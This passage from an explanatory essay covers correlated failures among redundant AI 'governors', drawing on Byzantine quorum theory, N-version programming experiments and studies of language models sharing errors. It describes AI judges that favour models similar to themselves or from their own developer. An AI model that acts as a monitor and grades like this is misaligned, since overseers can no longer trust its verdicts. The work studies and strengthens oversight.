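Adding six governors makes the risk from independent errors about thirteen times smaller but hardly reduces the risk from the shared cause. Testing the governors one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each is wrong 5% of the time in every row.

A shared cause also makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the errors are independent, a unanimous verdict from seven governors is wrong about one time in a billion. With the shared cause, it is wrong about one time in 75. The governors can't tell which case they are in by comparing answers, since they see seven matching answers either way.

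### Listing who may fail together

Using the number f means treating every group of f governors as equally likely to fail. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) replaced f with a list of the sets of members that may fail together, which they called a fail-prone system. The designer assumes that one of the listed sets contains all the faulty members. Malkhi and Reiter suggest that computers might belong in the same set if they are close together, are run by one organisation, or have identical hardware and software.

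Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer used similar lists in cryptography, in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*. Two conditions on such a list are especially useful:

- No two listed sets cover the whole group. An outsider who hears from every governor directly can then settle any factual question on which all the correct governors agree. She accepts an answer once the governors who gave it don't all fit in one listed set, because at least one of them must then be correct. The correct governors always pass this test. If they all fitted in one listed set, that set and the one containing the faulty governors would cover the group.
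- No three listed sets cover the whole group. The governors can then reach agreement among themselves by exchanging unsigned messages, even if the faulty ones tell different colleagues different things. Hirt and Maurer's work implies that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The usual limits are special cases. If the list contains every set of f members, two sets can cover a group of up to 2f members and three can cover up to 3f, so the conditions become n > 2f and n > 3f.

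The argument about quorums also applies here. A quorum now consists of everyone outside one listed set, so two quorums share everyone outside two listed sets. If no three listed sets cover the group, these shared members can't all belong to a third listed set, so at least one of them is correct. Malkhi and Reiter proved that a store of signed records, such as public-key certificates, has suitable quorums exactly when no three listed sets cover its servers. If the records are unsigned, a faulty server can also alter them, so no four listed sets may cover the servers, which corresponds to n > 4f.

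Both conditions appear again when people compute something jointly from private information. The protocols in *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* that rely on cryptography work if no two listed sets together cover the group, and the others work if no three do.

A list of which governors can fail together can justify designs that a limit on the number of failures would rule out. Suppose that four of the seven governors run on one AI model, the other three each run on a different model, and only one model can fail at a time. Four governors may fail together, and a group that had to survive any four failures would need thirteen members. But this group can survive the failure of any one model, because no three of the four models account for all seven governors. It can do so by giving each model a single vote, however many governors run on it. Malkhi and Reiter use this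 construction for networks made up of local clusters, any one of which may fail.

### Seven governors from two families

Suppose instead that four of the seven governors belong to model family A and three to family B, where each family consists of models that one company developed from a common base. If a flaw can affect a whole family, the list has two sets, one for each family, and together they cover the group. Even the weaker condition then fails, although seven governors with f = 2 seemed to satisfy the stronger one.

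Consider two situations:

- The water is high. A flaw in family A makes its four governors report that the level is normal, while the three in family B correctly report that it is high.
- The water is normal. The four governors in family A report this correctly, while a flaw in family B makes its three governors report that the level is high.

An outsider receives the same seven reports in both situations, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both. A majority vote gives the wrong answer in the first. Adding more governors from the same two families would not help.

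Two families can still be enough if there is a safe action to take when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A dam may have no such safe action, because opening the gate can flood the town and keeping it shut can let the water overflow the dam.

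An eighth governor from a third family would settle the factual question, since an outsider could then accept any answer that two families gave. The governors would need a fourth family to reach agreement among themselves with unsigned messages.

These conclusions depend on the list including every set of governors that might fail together. If family A and the eighth governor might fail together, they belong in one set, which again covers the whole group when combined with family B. If all the governors use the same gauge, the whole group is a listed set, and neither condition can hold.

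### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Designers want to assume that governors built by different people fail independently. Software engineers assumed the same of programs when they developed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result.

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They used 27 programs by students at two American universities, who each worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The system had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

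Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding errors gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways the points could be arranged. Drawing students from two universities did not prevent these overlaps, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

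Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers don't influence one another. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each programmer has a 50% chance of getting any given hard input wrong, and that every programmer handles the easy inputs correctly. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, though they did not establish that this explained their results.

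Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one application and fairly short programs, and most of the students had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objected that the critics had described it inaccurately.

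The comparison program was essential. In two earlier experiments, the researchers had treated a result as correct whenever both versions produced it, so they could have missed any error that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all their programs, including the comparison program, might share an unnoticed fault.

When a system must almost never fail, testing can't establish that its programs fail independently. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 10,000 runs. If they are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs, and confirming this would take hundreds of millions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify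 it either.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

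Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent thinkers too. For governors, however, it matters little whether a shared mistake comes from similar training or a misleading question.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies. In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, less than half the effect of a typical difference in one model's accuracy. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

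The researchers also simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of job applicants for interview. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If each firm had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the rejections weren't necessarily all errors.

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model judges another. If both would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially models from the judge's own company.

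Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with nine judges and 39 models. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for the models' confidence.

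Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the judge is therefore not enough to avoid favouritism. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

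Later studies have found shared errors in other tasks, though their results differ on how much a common developer matters. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. (A correlation of 0 means that errors coincide no more often than chance predicts, and 1 that they always coincide.) But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors were not noticeably more alike within a family than across families.

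*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between models and people is therefore more informative than the models' correlation alone, though it compares figures from different studies.

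The fact that two governors come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they will fail separately. A difference in capability may matter more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one with publicly available weights. But weaker judges are wrong more often, and the panels with the most independent evidence did not always give the most accurate majority.

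### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose that N judges are each right with probability p, and that the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ. The share of judges who are right varies from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this share, a standard measure of how widely it varies:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

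If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is positive and fixed, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many judges join. N correlated judges give the same variance as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. Researchers call this number of independent judges the effective number of votes, and it never exceeds 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges with an average correlation of 0.39 and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A shared tendency to see contradictions where there were none partly explains these shared errors.

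The effective number of votes describes how much a panel's results vary, not how accurate it is. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* had about 2.6 effective votes, but together they did better than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

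In the example of the seven governors, a shared cause that occurs 1% of the time gives their errors a correlation of only about 0.19. A single shared cause would have to occur about 2% of the time to produce a correlation of 0.4, which is close to the figures for several of these panels. More than two governors would then be wrong in about 2.1% of cases, more than five times as often as with independent errors. Real errors have many overlapping causes, so this is only a rough estimate.

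### Byzantine fault tolerance for AI governors

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building critical AI systems from 3f + 1 separate modules, which could be AI models or other programs. Every module receives the same input, and the system acts only when enough of them agree. To survive one faulty module, it needs four modules and so roughly four times the computing power. deVadoss and Artzt recommend a protocol such as PBFT, so that a faulty module can't divide the others by sending them different messages.

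In the Byzantine theorems, a correct member is one that follows its program. An AI module with a flaw from its training can follow its program and still give a dangerous answer. The threshold therefore protects against bad answers only if f includes every module that is wrong about the question. The number of wrong modules changes from question to question and may be much larger for hard ones.

A fourth module, added to protect against contradictory messages, may also be unnecessary. If one company runs all the modules and a trusted program collects their votes directly, no module can send different messages to the others. Three modules are then enough to outvote one that is wrong on a factual question, although the vote collector becomes a trust anchor. When one operator runs all the modules, shared mistakes seem a more likely problem than contradictory messages.

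deVadoss and Artzt recognise this problem. They write that the guarantee is void if a single flaw affects more than f modules, and that modules with the same bias or flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They therefore recommend different designs, training data and hardware, ideally from several suppliers. But they propose the architecture without testing it, and the evidence on language models suggests that a change of supplier alone may achieve little. One of their own examples uses three instances of a single AI model with slightly different training or instructions, which is too few for their formula and leaves most of the causes of failure in common.

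Such a system could still be worthwhile. Suppose each of four modules is wrong 5% of the time. Two or more are wrong at once in 1.4% of cases if their errors are independent, and in about 2.6% if a single shared cause gives the errors a correlation of 0.4. With that shared cause, using four modules instead of one would roughly halve the risk, whereas independent errors would reduce it by almost three quarters.

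The voting rule matters too. In deVadoss and Artzt's example of a self-driving car, four modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, a fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. Driving on is right if the fifth module is faulty, but disastrous if it is the only one with a clear view. They accept that a majority rule can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects, and suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions. A single faulty module could then block every such action.

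Requiring approvals to draw on different sources of evidence can work better than just counting votes. In payment-approval tests reported in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), requiring approvals based on at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

The Space Shuttle, which deVadoss and Artzt cite as a precedent, had four main computers running the same software. If one broke down, the other three could outvote it, but a mistake in the software could have affected all four. The designers therefore added a fifth computer with independently written software. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that an AI system could use a simple program with fixed rules as a backup for its neural networks. For the dam, such a program would also need its own water gauge.
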